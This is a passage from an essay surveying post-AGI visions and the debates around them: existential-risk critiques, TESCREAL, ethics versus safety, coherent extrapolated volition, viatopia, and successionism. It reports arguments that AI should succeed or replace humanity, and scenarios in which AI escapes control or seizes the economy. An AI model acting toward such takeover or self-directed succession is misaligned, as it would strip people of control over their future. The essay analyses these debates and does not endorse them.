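Economists object that there will always be some work worth paying a person to do. Duvenaud agrees in principle, but thinks employing people could become more trouble than it is worth. A harder objection is that obedient AI systems would warn their owners and help them respond. He calls this the biggest reason for hope, but doubts it is enough, because people can see a world war coming and still fail to prevent it. Governments may also allow citizens only a restricted version of AI that won't help them organise against the state.

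Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud, said that some readers found these scenarios very unlikely, while others thought they were likely but not necessarily undesirable. The second group disagrees with Duvenaud about what the future should be, rather than about his forecast. Staying silent about the long-run future is meant to postpone this kind of disagreement.

On 14 July 2025 Duvenaud and his colleagues held a workshop on what a stable society might look like after AGI. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, the organisers chose the participants carefully from universities, companies, governments and charities. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether cooperative societies could compete with "locusts", his term for agents that use every resource to copy themselves as fast as possible. Richard Ngo argued that future beings will differ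 so much in power that people should aim for relationships like that between parent and child.

Two of the speakers disagreed about how competition between states affects their citizens. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist, presented historical work with Allan Dafoe on how technological competition can push states to treat their own citizens worse. Liam Patell of GovAI, a research organisation, replied with a model from evolutionary game theory in which citizens' welfare can survive if only two states are competing.

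Duvenaud hoped the workshop would make more people realise that "there is still basically no plan or positive vision out there", but worried that it would instead make it look as though experts were calmly handling the situation. In his *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, he wrote that the best plan still seemed to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". He wished he had pressed the speakers for more precise predictions, even implausible ones, and suspected that experts speculate too little because it looks amateurish. He and his colleagues announced a second workshop for December 2025, alongside a major machine-learning conference in San Diego, and listed speakers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

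Someone who favours silence can reply that talking about ideals would not change any of this. If competition pushes people aside, a shared picture of a good future won't give a hospital a reason to keep its human surgeon. Agreements that restrain competition might, and campaigners can present them as protection against a danger. Almost everyone wants people to keep control of their governments, so campaigners could defend that goal without mentioning uploaded minds. Most of the workshop's talks were about pressures and institutions, and few described an ideal society.

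This reply is persuasive until protecting people becomes expensive. Duvenaud expects that some people may come to call it "speciesist" to reserve resources for humans when those resources could support far more machine minds. A government would then have to decide how much to spend on people who produce nothing, which would require a view on the value of humans and machines.

People could also hope to leave such decisions to a trustworthy superintelligence. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse call that plan "tempting" (quoted in Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*), but they warn that some challenges will arrive before such a machine can help. Duvenaud's argument is therefore a good reason to discuss now who will control AI and how people will keep their income and political influence, but a much weaker reason to settle now whether an uploaded mind is the same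 person as the original.

### Who gets to define a good future

A small group may also have built its own idea of a good future into the study of risk. The researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made this charge in their 2021 paper "Democratising Risk". In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer recalled that effective altruists funded, staffed and drove the field of existential risk, and that by 2021 she and Kemp thought much of its methodology "made no sense".

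They were criticising what they called the techno-utopian approach. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a hostile survey of speculation about AI that draws heavily on their paper, describes this approach as a combination of transhumanism, the utilitarian aim of maximising total well-being, and strong longtermism. Strong longtermism is the view that the best choice is usually the one with the best expected effects on the distant future.

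The charge depends on the second half of Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which concerns humanity's potential. Grba points out that this half puts a nuclear holocaust in the same category as a sustainable and fair society that never makes major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp saw no clear reason why someone who cares most about equality, freedom or virtue should be horrified by a future without industry.

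Cremer and Kemp argued that these values also affect the advice the field gives. Researchers who want an advanced technological future have a reason to dislike bans, and may prefer to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, an approach the field calls differential technological development. They complained that the field's leading texts often dismiss stopping a technology as infeasible, and that someone with other values might think this advice increases the danger. They wanted a wider range of disciplines in the field and more democratic policymaking.

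In a forum post about *Democratising Risk*, Cremer described what happened before the paper was published. The published text was version 28, and she and Kemp had chosen about half of its more than 20 reviewers because they were likely to be sceptical. Some reviewers, often senior scholars, told them that no techno-utopian approach existed or that it was not dominant, and then tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders who shared that approach. She wrote that she and Kemp did not know whether the fear was justified. Other effective altruists argued with them courteously and improved the paper, and many thanked them privately for writing something they would not have dared to write themselves.

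Several funders replied publicly. MacAskill said he was sorry that people had discouraged them and offered to help find money for critics of effective altruism and longtermism. Another funder promised that such criticism would not count against them or their institutions in his decisions. A third wrote that whoever had predicted anger did not speak for Open Philanthropy, one of the field's main funders.

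These promises are evidence against deliberate retaliation by the people who made them. But less prominent critics may still have had reason to fear, and one commenter wrote anonymously because open disagreement would "probably destroy any prospects" of a job in the movement. Scholars who expect punishment will keep quiet even if no funder intends to punish anyone.

Readers also criticized the paper itself. A commenter called Rubi found it too broad and thought it often asserted problems without arguing for them. Rubi also said it ignored the case for differential development and the difficulty of including future generations in a democratic process. Another reader would not call a future without industry acceptable, because nearly half of all children might die, as they once did. Cremer answered that the paper was closer to a research agenda. She and Kemp had listed questions that the field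 had not settled, and they took no position on many of them.

Her proposals for the movement went further than the paper, and included breaking up the large funding bodies and giving ordinary members more control over grants. She and Kemp discussed such reforms on the podcast Critiques of EA (2023), whose notes link to a rebuttal titled "The EA community does not own its donors' money". Donors are usually entitled to pay for work they believe in, as a religious charity does, but this defence is less convincing when the work could decide how everyone lives.

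Cremer and Kemp's argument can also be used to defend silence about the long-run future. If a small group has no right to choose humanity's future, perhaps it should keep its idea of utopia private. A group that only tries to prevent extinction leaves the choice to a later and larger public, as a long reflection or viatopia is also meant to do.

Loi and colleagues, writing for the campaign organization AlgorithmWatch, deny that such a group would be neutral. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but they describe an "illusion of neutrality" in which people concentrate on catastrophes that almost everyone opposes. They argue that this focus looks impartial but draws attention away from present harms that are harder to measure, and lets people avoid democratic disputes about trade-offs.

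They object mainly to the calculation that even a 1% chance of preventing extinction outweighs any benefit to the living, because preventing it would allow an almost unlimited number of people to live. A violation of someone's dignity can't outweigh that chance, because nobody knows how to put a number on it. They also worry about the movement's political influence. In 2022, Open Philanthropy's fellowship programme placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich, who the following year became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. The placement shows that the movement had access to a lawmaker, but not whether the fellow promoted any particular vision.

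In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the essayist Ozy Brennan answers the point about calculation by arguing that people who worry about AI generally expect it soon, and that very few of them rely on tiny probabilities. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within 30 years will give it priority whether or not she counts people not yet born. The charge of false neutrality therefore has little force against a campaigner who fears for the living, and much more against someone who counts lost potential as a catastrophe but will not discuss what that potential is.

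### How critics found the visions

Avoiding debate can't hide a vision that has already been published, and critics had plenty of material to draw on. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, published in spring 2023, the philosopher Alice Crary describes how longtermism came to wide public attention. MacAskill's book on the subject became a bestseller in the summer of 2022 and brought him a profile in the *New Yorker*, an appearance on *The Daily Show* and an endorsement from Elon Musk. Crary calls this a "coming out party" for a tradition that most of the public had not noticed.

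The mood changed that November, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. FTX was one of the movement's largest funders, and its charitable fund had committed $14 million to MacAskill's main organisation. A court later sentenced FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, to 25 years in prison for fraud and related crimes. Journalists accused longtermists of indulging their donors' techno-utopian fantasies and ignoring where the money came from.

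Crary thought this criticism was correct but incomplete, because it did not address the philosophy. She wrote that longtermists believe every additional person with a good enough life makes the world better. On this view, extinction is vastly worse than a disaster that kills billions but leaves some survivors, and climate change matters less than AI. She cited MacAskill's "best guess" that some people would survive fifteen degrees of warming. She also cited a younger longtermist's argument that saving lives in rich countries does more for humanity's future, because people there are generally more innovative.

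Grba went back further, to a 1996 email to the extropians' mailing list in which Bostrom used a racial slur and claimed that white people were more intelligent than black people. Bostrom apologised in 2023, but Grba objects that he did not withdraw the claim about intelligence. Grba also quotes Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk, which uses the phrase "dysgenic pressures" for the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children. These texts would have remained on record whatever AI researchers left out of their public statements in the 2010s.

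Gebru and Torres used such material for a more systematic attack on seven ideas, which they call TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises how they connect these ideas to eugenics. The first eugenicists encouraged people with traits they admired to have children, and tried to stop people they considered unfit from doing so. A second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make it possible to improve people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres place the TESCREAL ideas in this second wave.

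Gebru and Torres support the connection with four observations. The ideologies share ancestors and supporters, and they promise both a paradise and an apocalypse. Gebru and Torres also find discriminatory attitudes in the community, including a preoccupation with IQ. Billionaires who hold these views, or share the utopian vision behind them, have put tens of billions of dollars into the movement. Gebru and Torres concede that not everyone who wants to build AGI accepts these ideologies, but they think the ideologies drive the race to build it.

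The rest of Gebru and Torres's argument is about engineering and accountability. An engineer can test a system with a defined purpose, such as reading X-rays, by checking whether it reads them correctly. Nobody can design a complete set of tests for a system that is supposed to do anything at all, so Gebru and Torres consider such a system inherently unsafe. They add that talk of extinction lets companies present themselves as guardians of humanity while releasing harmful products. They want researchers to build systems with narrow, well-defined tasks. A reader can accept the testing argument without accepting the paper's claims about eugenics, and many people who have never heard of the extropians would probably find the testing argument the most persuasive part of the paper.

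The acronym soon reached a wider audience. TIME described the research in a profile of Gebru. Torres traced AI's "boosters" and "doomers" to the same set of ideologies in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*.

Brennan grants that the label can help outsiders. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that human minds are not unique and that intelligence descended from humanity should spread to the stars. Many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions like these without stating or even noticing them. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the seven ideas as if they accepted them all, when an effective altruist, for example, may worry about AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman.

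Brennan also lists things that all social movements do but Torres frowns on, including avoiding needless controversy and advising people on how to talk to journalists. The list shows that a critic who already suspects a hidden agenda may treat tact as further proof of one.

### The quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed it. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe how the letter angered another group of researchers, who thought it focused too much on speculative dangers and ignored harms the industry was already causing.

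AI ethics researchers accused AI safety researchers of exaggerating what AI can do, of coming from a narrow social group, and of taking money and attention from people whom AI was already hurting. Some used the TESCREAL argument to claim that the whole safety agenda rested on a corrupt ideology. Safety researchers replied that their critics dismissed the danger of uncontrollable AI without sound arguments, and often with ridicule. Leading AI companies added to the suspicion. Grba notes that they warn of existential danger and often argue that only prominent firms, such as themselves, should have a licence to build AGI.

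The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström places himself mostly on the safety side. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) writes that demands for the other camp to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, though he had expected them from both sides. He also questions whether attention to one field comes at the expense of the other, citing two preliminary studies from 2023. Grunewald found that AI ethics gained considerable attention and resources after that spring's safety campaigns, though much else had changed at the same time. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who had encountered concerns about AI safety became more supportive of dealing with AI ethics problems. Häggström considers neither study conclusive, but they make it harder to assume that the two fields compete for a fixed amount of public concern.

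Bristow and colleagues call the division between AI safety and AI ethics a false binary. Both groups want strong regulation, support many of the same proposals, and doubt that companies take responsibility seriously. Both also worry that design flaws built into AI today will be harder to fix later. Bristow and colleagues trace much of the quarrel to a factual disagreement over how likely AI is to escape human control. The groups' values also differ. Safety researchers tend to count the interests of as many people as possible, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to people who are already disadvantaged.

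People within each camp also disagree, for instance about whether companies should release their models openly. Bristow and colleagues fear that these differences will disappear if everyone has to join one of two sides. A community needs what they call "surprising validators", people whose support for a claim carries weight because their own group would normally reject it. A specialist in algorithmic bias who takes the risk of extinction seriously can persuade colleagues who would ignore Yudkowsky, but this will be harder if they start to see her as a traitor.

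This quarrel had several features of a culture war, even though no political party had started it. Leaving posthuman life out of technical papers for years had not prevented it.

### Whether openness would have softened the attacks

Openness would probably have done little to satisfy critics who reject the visions themselves. Crary would not have thought better of longtermism if more longtermists had explained it, and Gebru and Torres would have had more passages to quote in their criticism. Openness also would not have ended the dispute over how likely AI is to escape control.

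Open debate about the long-run future could have weakened the accusation of concealment. Gebru and Torres claim that people building AGI use the language of safety to avoid accountability, and Gleiberman's phrase "Trojan horse" implies that the real goal is hidden inside an acceptable one. Such accusations are harder to make against people who state their goals openly.

Hidden aims can also damage trust in a group's unrelated claims. Suppose a senator supports a rule on reporting AI accidents because a safety group recommended it. A journalist then tells her that the group's founders hope uploaded minds will one day replace biological humans. The rule is as good as before, but the senator relied on the group for facts she could not check, such as how often accidents happen, and she may now wonder what else it has failed to mention. She might have refused to meet the group at all if she had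 known about the founders' hopes from the beginning, but the group risks losing more later by staying silent.

It matters whether people merely leave something out or deny it. A campaigner who doesn't bring up uploading at a hearing on accident reports is keeping to the subject. If Cremer's account is right, her reviewers did more damage by telling her that the techno-utopian approach did not exist and then trying to protect it from criticism. Their response became part of her case against the field.

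The publicity for MacAskill's book is the closest thing to a test of openness. He argued for longtermism to a large audience, and according to Crary most of the early coverage was favourable. Then FTX collapsed, so nobody can tell how long the goodwill would have lasted otherwise.

Researchers who never shared the founders' hopes may have the most to gain from open discussion. As long as they say nothing about the future they want, outsiders will judge them by what Bostrom and the extropians wrote decades ago. If they described their own hopes, critics would have some new targets but would find it harder to treat the field as a single ideology.

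In a debate, critics would also have to be more specific. Torres has called for humility, lower birth rates and living more in tune with nature, and in places for an end to technological innovation. Brennan finds this vision "opaque at best" and asks what would happen in such a world to premature babies who need machines to stay alive.

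## Agreeing on a process instead of an outcome

People who fear a fight over rival utopias but don't want to avoid the subject can discuss how humanity should choose its future and leave open what it chooses. A transhumanist and a follower of Kass might then support the same plan, just as rival parties accept the same election rules while each hopes to win. Yudkowsky, Ord, MacAskill and the engineer Eric Drexler have all made proposals of this kind, but they disagree about what people need to settle now.

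### Coherent extrapolated volition

The oldest proposal, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), is for a superintelligent machine to predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The machine would act only where those predicted wishes agree.

Yudkowsky explains the idea with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so a helpful friend would give him box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to murder Steve and claims that Steve is a danger to others. In fact Fred hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become a person without hatred. The person Fred hopes to become would be horrified by the murder, so Yudkowsky doesn't count it as something Fred wants in the relevant sense.

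The starting design fixes whose wishes count and how the machine extrapolates them. Every living human counts, and the programmers count no more than anyone else. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, and it takes less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky had come to doubt by the time he published the essay that these weights belonged in the starting design, because people required to compromise on everything would find it hard to remove that requirement. The design leaves the rest open, and humanity's extrapolated wishes could produce a constitution, a legislature, a different machine or an orderly shutdown.

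One of Yudkowsky's seven aims was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the starting design. To show how this might work, he imagined al-Qaeda programmers, skilled and cautious enough to build such a machine, asking what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building one. He would refuse if they told him to obey the Qur'an, but they could advise him to distrust his present opinions and include the whole world in the extrapolation. They would then have reason to follow the same advice. Yudkowsky admitted he didn't know whether several projects this cautious would still find something to fight over.

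He developed the idea further in the Arbital encyclopedia entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, where he compares the AI to a scientific method. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron would each object to an AI programmed with the other's figure, but both could accept one that works out the answer from evidence. He concedes that this is easier before the AI has produced an answer, so the agreement depends partly on nobody knowing who is right.

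Yudkowsky did not want people to spend their time guessing what the machine would decide. In 2004 he announced prices for arguing about it on his mailing list: $10 for 48 hours, or $1,000 for a pass that lasted until the Singularity. He considered such arguments enjoyable but useless while nobody knew how to build a safe machine, a reason for restraint unrelated to public opinion.

### The long reflection

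Ord proposed that people do the reflecting themselves. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he placed the long reflection after humanity had made itself safe and before it carried out whatever future it chose. During this stage, people would be "free to contemplate the range of futures that lie open before us", in a passage quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*.

Ord's plan specifies the order of the stages but not the final outcome. Its supporters have suggested very different lengths for the middle stage, the long reflection. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes suggestions ranging from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's perhaps a million years.

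A pause could prevent conflict by removing the need to hurry. A group that wants to fill the galaxy with uploaded minds and a group that wants to leave it empty can keep talking as long as neither can act first. But if one group can launch its ships during the pause, the others have a reason to launch theirs sooner. Somebody therefore has to enforce the pause for centuries, and people would have to agree on who that is before the pause begins.

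The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* reports a related criticism that making humanity safe will almost certainly require large, irreversible decisions about world government, space settlement and the enhancement of human minds. These are the decisions people were supposed to make during the reflection. If the criticism is right, humanity cannot cleanly separate becoming safe from choosing a future.

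The pause might also damage the thinking it was meant to protect. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises the concern that restricting physical progress could make people less rational and less capable of moral progress, though it allows that a better version of the plan might escape this criticism.

### Sharing a much larger total

Drexler (2024) argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that people fight over resources partly because they expect the total to stay about the same. If advanced AI could multiply that total a thousandfold, a fair share would give each side nearly everything it wanted, and a side that tried to take the rest would risk losing that share.

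Suppose two groups each own 1 unit of resources, and new technology will raise the total to 2,000. If they share equally, each gets 1,000 for certain. If they fight, the winner takes 1,999 and the loser keeps its original unit.

For most people, each extra unit matters less than the one before. A simple way to represent this is to count every tenfold increase as equally valuable, so that 1 unit is worth 0, 10 units are worth 1, and 1,000 units are worth 3. On this scale, 1,999 units are worth only about 3.3. Sharing is worth 3, while fighting at even odds is worth half of 3.3, or about 1.65. A group would need a better than 91% chance of winning to prefer fighting.

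The calculation is different for a group that values resources without diminishing returns, so that twice as much is always twice as good. A fight at even odds gives it 1,000 units on average, the same as sharing, so it will prefer to fight if it thinks it is even slightly stronger than its rival. The table shows the chance of winning above which each kind of group would rather fight than share.

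| Growth in total resources | Diminishing returns | No diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| From 2 units to 3 | 58% | 50% |
| From 2 units to 2,000 | 91% | 50% |

Growth makes the first kind of group much more peaceful and has no effect on the second. The cost of war also discourages fighting a little. If fighting destroys a tenth of the larger total, the second kind of group needs a 56% chance of winning for war to be worthwhile.

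In a 2026 interview, Wiblin said that all sane people have diminishing returns, and MacAskill agreed. This is plausible for houses and holidays, but less so for visions of the future. To the strict utilitarian in Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", a second galaxy is worth as much as the first. A reader of the Arbital entry argued more generally that growth can satisfy people who want happy, normal lives, but that many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and those wishes compete for resources however large the total becomes.

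Drexler accepts some limits to his argument. He thinks great wealth would somewhat ease rivalry over status, since the rich could stay ahead while everyone lived well, but he calls the desire for power over others "problematic". His argument also requires people to see the whole gain in advance. If they divide it in many small steps, each step may look like the usual contest over a slightly larger total.

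This gives Drexler a reason to oppose silence. In a 2018 talk to effective altruists, he said that growth on this scale had no place in serious policy discussion. He recommended starting with milder versions that officials could take seriously, such as very cheap solar power instead of energy on the scale of the solar system. Governments could then have draft agreements ready when AI made the larger gains believable. Leaders who have never considered such gains would presumably bargain as if the total to be divided were fixed.

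### Viatopia

MacAskill introduced viatopia publicly in 2025 and explained it in a later essay for Forethought, the research institute where he works. He compares it to a good education, which will help a teenager with almost anything she chooses to do with her life, even if she doesn't yet know what that is. The political philosopher John Rawls gave the name "primary goods" to things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill looks for similar goods for a whole society, and tentatively lists material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and very low levels of catastrophic risk. He also wants to keep many futures possible and to arrange public debate so that better arguments win over time.

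He proposes that people agree on these conditions and let a society that has them choose the destination. Nobody would have to give up their own ideal, and many moral views could flourish side by side. The long reflection is one form viatopia could take, but he thinks there may be others.

According to a summary of the 2026 interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill compares agreeing on a process to the convention that wrote the United States Constitution. He would lock in a way of deliberating that allows experiments, but not a result. The summary also lists questions he leaves open, including how widely to spread power and whether to give it to humans, AI systems or future generations.

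The delegates of 1787 had to decide who counted as a member. They let the states count three-fifths of their enslaved population towards seats in Congress, though enslaved people had no vote. Americans could amend the Constitution, but they ended slavery only after a civil war. The comparison supports MacAskill's view that a process can outlast its authors' opinions, but it also shows how much damage a process can do when it excludes people it should include.

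### Believers who reject the freedom on offer

A religious community might believe that nobody should be free to redesign the human mind. A promise that its members may refuse the technology would do little for them, because they object to other people using it and may regard the temptation as a harm to their children. MacAskill wants to keep many futures possible, including one that they want to rule out permanently. A long reflection would suit them better for a while, since nobody could take irreversible steps, but it would treat the question as undecided when they believe God has answered it.

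Yudkowsky replies that a process based on people's better-informed wishes can discover religious truth. If some scripture really is the source of all goodness, people who knew more would recognise this. If they would not want a machine without a soul to predict them at all, the process should stop. A believer could answer that faith comes from revelation and obedience, so thinking faster is the wrong test. She might also suspect that Yudkowsky expects her extrapolated self to lose its faith. He suggested as much when he discussed letting the al-Qaeda programmers inspect the result before the machine acted. He wanted them to "think of Islam triumphant, and not be tempted to meddle", rather than find out that everyone would end up an atheist. Agreement on the process would be fragile if it lasted only while one side misjudged its prospects.

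A libertarian with the opposite worry told Yudkowsky that a majority of extrapolated wishes could end up coercing a minority, and Yudkowsky agreed. He still refused to write a bill of rights into the machine, because he expected to get at least three rights out of ten wrong, and because imposing his own list would amount to taking over the world. He preferred to start with a collective decision because humanity could later replace it with individual freedom, whereas a system that gave each person separate control could never return to a collective one. Without a bill of rights, the religious community keeps a chance of winning, but the libertarian has no guarantee against coercion. No starting rule can satisfy both, and Yudkowsky conceded that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

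Forming separate communities may not end the conflict. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, calls a world of many self-governing cultures arguably the closest thing to a consensus among effective altruists, rationalists and related groups, but he describes a trade-off between protecting a culture and letting people move. Outside ideas may dissolve a religious community if its borders are open, while closing them lets it keep its way of life but prevents a child who stops believing from leaving. Someone outside the community would have to decide whether to guarantee her exit, and her parents could see that guarantee as an attack on their religion.

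### A group that outgrows the rest

Even if everyone accepts equal votes, one group could gain a majority by growing faster. If it begins with 1% of the population and grows 1% a year faster than everyone else, it will have a majority after about 460 years, which is within the shortest period proposed for a long reflection. A group of digital minds that started with the same share and doubled every year while the others stayed the same size would need less than seven years. Carlsmith's fast-copying "locusts" could win any such election without persuading anyone.

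Yudkowsky's proposal offers some protection, because it starts from the people alive at one moment and weighs how strongly they feel. A minority with firm convictions could block a much larger group that cares only a little. But a fixed date gives groups a reason to grow before then, and people born later would depend on the goodwill of those who were included.

Other remedies have similar drawbacks. Giving each culture a fixed number of seats would stop a fast-growing group from taking over, but it would also give a shrinking group lasting power over people who outnumber it. Ramsahoye favours a virtual parliament in which AI representatives speak for cultures. Somebody would still need to decide what counts as a culture, and whether one that splits in two gets twice as many seats.

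Separate communities face this danger too. Ramsahoye warns that an expansionist culture could absorb all the others. If the others shut out migrants and foreign ideas to protect themselves, they may survive only as closed societies that nobody can leave. He hopes for borders open enough to allow movement and moral progress but strong enough to prevent a hostile takeover.

### Whether machines take part

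Anyone who designs the process also has to decide whether machine minds take part. Successionists would regard a vote among humans alone as rigged. In 2004 Yudkowsky wanted to begin with living humans and let them decide later whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. A designer could treat conscious machines the same way, but their inclusion would then depend on the votes of people who might benefit from excluding them.

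The Arbital entry gives several reasons for starting with humans. Including other minds might build in a moral error, and humans can always include them later if they decide they should. Animals might also turn out to have preferences that people would regret including. Another reason is political: animals and distant aliens can't withdraw their support from the project if it leaves them out.

Oddly, the political reason would exclude a helpless machine that can suffer and include a dangerous one that feels nothing, because only the dangerous one could wreck the agreement. The entry includes infants and isolated tribes, who have no power over the project either, because ignoring powerless living people seems unkind and because they will have to live in the future that the process creates. Both reasons could also apply to a conscious machine.

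MacAskill lists the role of AI systems as an open question, but he partly answers it with one of his suggestions. In the transcript published by 80,000 Hours, he considers giving AI systems a broad goal of their own, a world "where power is broadly distributed, and AIs are not in charge". AI systems could have some say in such a world, but not the final say. This may be a sensible precaution when nobody can verify their goals, but people would still be deciding who governs before the reflection that was supposed to settle such matters.

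MacAskill also wants people to be able to make deals with AI systems that have goals of their own, which raises the problem of diminishing returns again. He values the world economy very roughly at a quadrillion dollars. An AI that had no diminishing returns, and so valued every extra dollar equally, would refuse any offer below $500 trillion if it had an even chance of seizing the whole economy. He therefore proposes training AI systems to prefer a modest, certain reward to a gamble. If that works, Drexler's argument for sharing could apply to AI systems too, but only because humans had shaped the systems' preferences before negotiating with them.

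Foresight Institute's *Intelligent Voluntary Cooperation & Paretotropism* suggests avoiding comparisons between minds. There may be no common scale for measuring what a human and a machine each gain from an agreement, but if both have goals and make choices, each can accept or refuse a bargain. This approach works for trade between two parties that already own something. It doesn't settle how to divide what nobody owns yet, such as distant galaxies, or whether a thousand copies of one machine count as one party or a thousand.

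### Fighting over admission instead

The same reader of the Arbital entry listed some of the ways in which people could argue about who counts:

- Alice wants equal weight for every living person.
- Bob wants to include every creature whose wishes a machine could extrapolate.
- Carol, who is rich, wants weight to follow present influence.
- Dennis, who is old-fashioned, wants to count everyone who has ever lived.
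- Evelyn, who has many children, wants to count the people who would have existed in future generations.

Yudkowsky answers that "everyone now alive" is the natural group to include, because it is simple and covers everyone who takes part in the current political process. One reader didn't think this choice stood out enough to settle the argument, and also pointed out that a rule designed to prevent conflict would give the most influence to those best able to cause it. Equal votes greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs, so the fairest rule may not be the one most likely to keep the peace.

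The rule for combining votes can be just as contentious. In 2023 Yudkowsky agreed that a criticism by Thomas Cederborg was reason enough to reject one bargaining method, in which people negotiate knowing that a randomly chosen person will become dictator if talks fail. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. A 1% chance of hell then outweighs a 99% chance of a good future, and the rest of humanity would surrender all its resources to avoid the random choice of a dictator.

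He had already become less willing to trust everyone equally. In 2004 he accepted that 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, and thought that altering the process to prevent this would defeat its purpose. He allowed the programmers only the right to switch the machine off. The Arbital entry describes a more elaborate check, in which the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors, weighted by how much they contributed, can veto the result. After a veto, the machine would try again, leaving out the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would ignore everyone else if given unchecked power. The entry defends the veto by arguing that fairness does not oblige people to run a machine they would regret building. But the veto gives contributors a power that a farmer who has never heard of the project does not have.

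Agreeing on a process therefore avoids some conflict and turns much of the rest into a dispute over who gets a say and how much. It works best for people who mainly want a secure and prosperous life and can accept others living differently, and badly for those who want to control what happens everywhere, including some of the people with the most ambitious visions. The new dispute may also be easier to turn into a culture war than the old one. Few voters have an opinion about how to weigh extrapolated wishes, but most could quickly form one about whether a machine should vote or whether large families should count for more.

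Temporary rules might lower the stakes. Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill's 2025 essay series, lists explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep options open. A government could reserve the vote for humans for twenty years and promise to reconsider. People who want machines to take part would find that decision easier to accept, although the machines would have no vote on whether to renew the rule.

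## The dispute over whether AI should replace humanity

Successionists would welcome or accept AI replacing humanity, which goes further than wanting AI to have the vote. Some of them now argue for this in public, and politicians, religious writers and AI executives have begun to speak out against them.

### The case for a successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organises meetings about what he calls a "worthy successor". He means an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it "determine the future path of life itself", according to an extract from a Wired report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. He told Wired that his 2025 meeting in San Francisco was about a posthuman transition, not AI that "eternally serves as a tool for humanity".

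He starts from the view that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), he compares humanity to a torch that carries this flame. If machines could carry it much further, and feel kinds of bliss that people cannot imagine, he sees no reason to tie morality forever to "23 chromosomes".

By this argument, a machine that felt nothing would not be a worthy successor. In a January 2026 conversation for the NonZero Newsletter (2026), Faggella and the writer Robert Wright discussed which kinds of succession to avoid and whether the word "successionist" fits Faggella. Someone who wants a worthy successor could therefore support much of the same safety research as someone who wants no successor.

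Other successionists argue that replacement is coming anyway. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, an essay hostile to successionism, quotes Rich Sutton's view that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that people should not resist it, even though the machines may "displace us from existence". It also quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec's older prediction that "the children of our minds" will flourish after humans are gone. But a forecast alone can't show that replacement would be good, or that delaying it would be pointless.

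Robin Hanson argues that our great-great-grandchildren will probably hold values we would dislike, but that few people think this entitles us to control them. He regards AI systems as descendants too, because they grow out of human culture, and asks why we should be so much more afraid of their values drifting from ours.

Effective accelerationism, a movement founded in 2022 by the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wants to develop AI as fast as possible. According to Vox, Verdon describes faith in a universal drive towards greater intelligence, and has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The movement's emphasis on speed fits poorly with Faggella's position, since someone who races ahead has little time to check whether the successor is worthy. Its wealthy admirers include Marc Andreessen, but an investor may like the movement because he dislikes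 regulation, without wanting humanity to be replaced.

The best-known quarrel on the subject was between Google co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk. According to Vox, Page accused Musk of "speciesism", a word modelled on racism, in 2015 because Page thought people should let digital minds take over and Musk disagreed. Vox's account is brief and second-hand, and it is weak evidence that Page would have welcomed human extinction, because digital minds could hold power while people lived on.

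Musk didn't necessarily disagree with his opponents about what would happen; he may have shared their forecast but wanted to prevent it. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that he has said for more than a decade that superintelligence will leave people "like pet Labradors", though he also backs technology that would connect brains to computers and help humans keep up.

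### The case for keeping humanity

Successionists sometimes combine the claim that AI should make the decisions with the stronger claim that a world without humans could be as good as ours, or better, if its machines had rich enough experiences. Their opponents prefer to separate the two. Someone might welcome a court run by an incorruptible AI and still be horrified by a world without humans.

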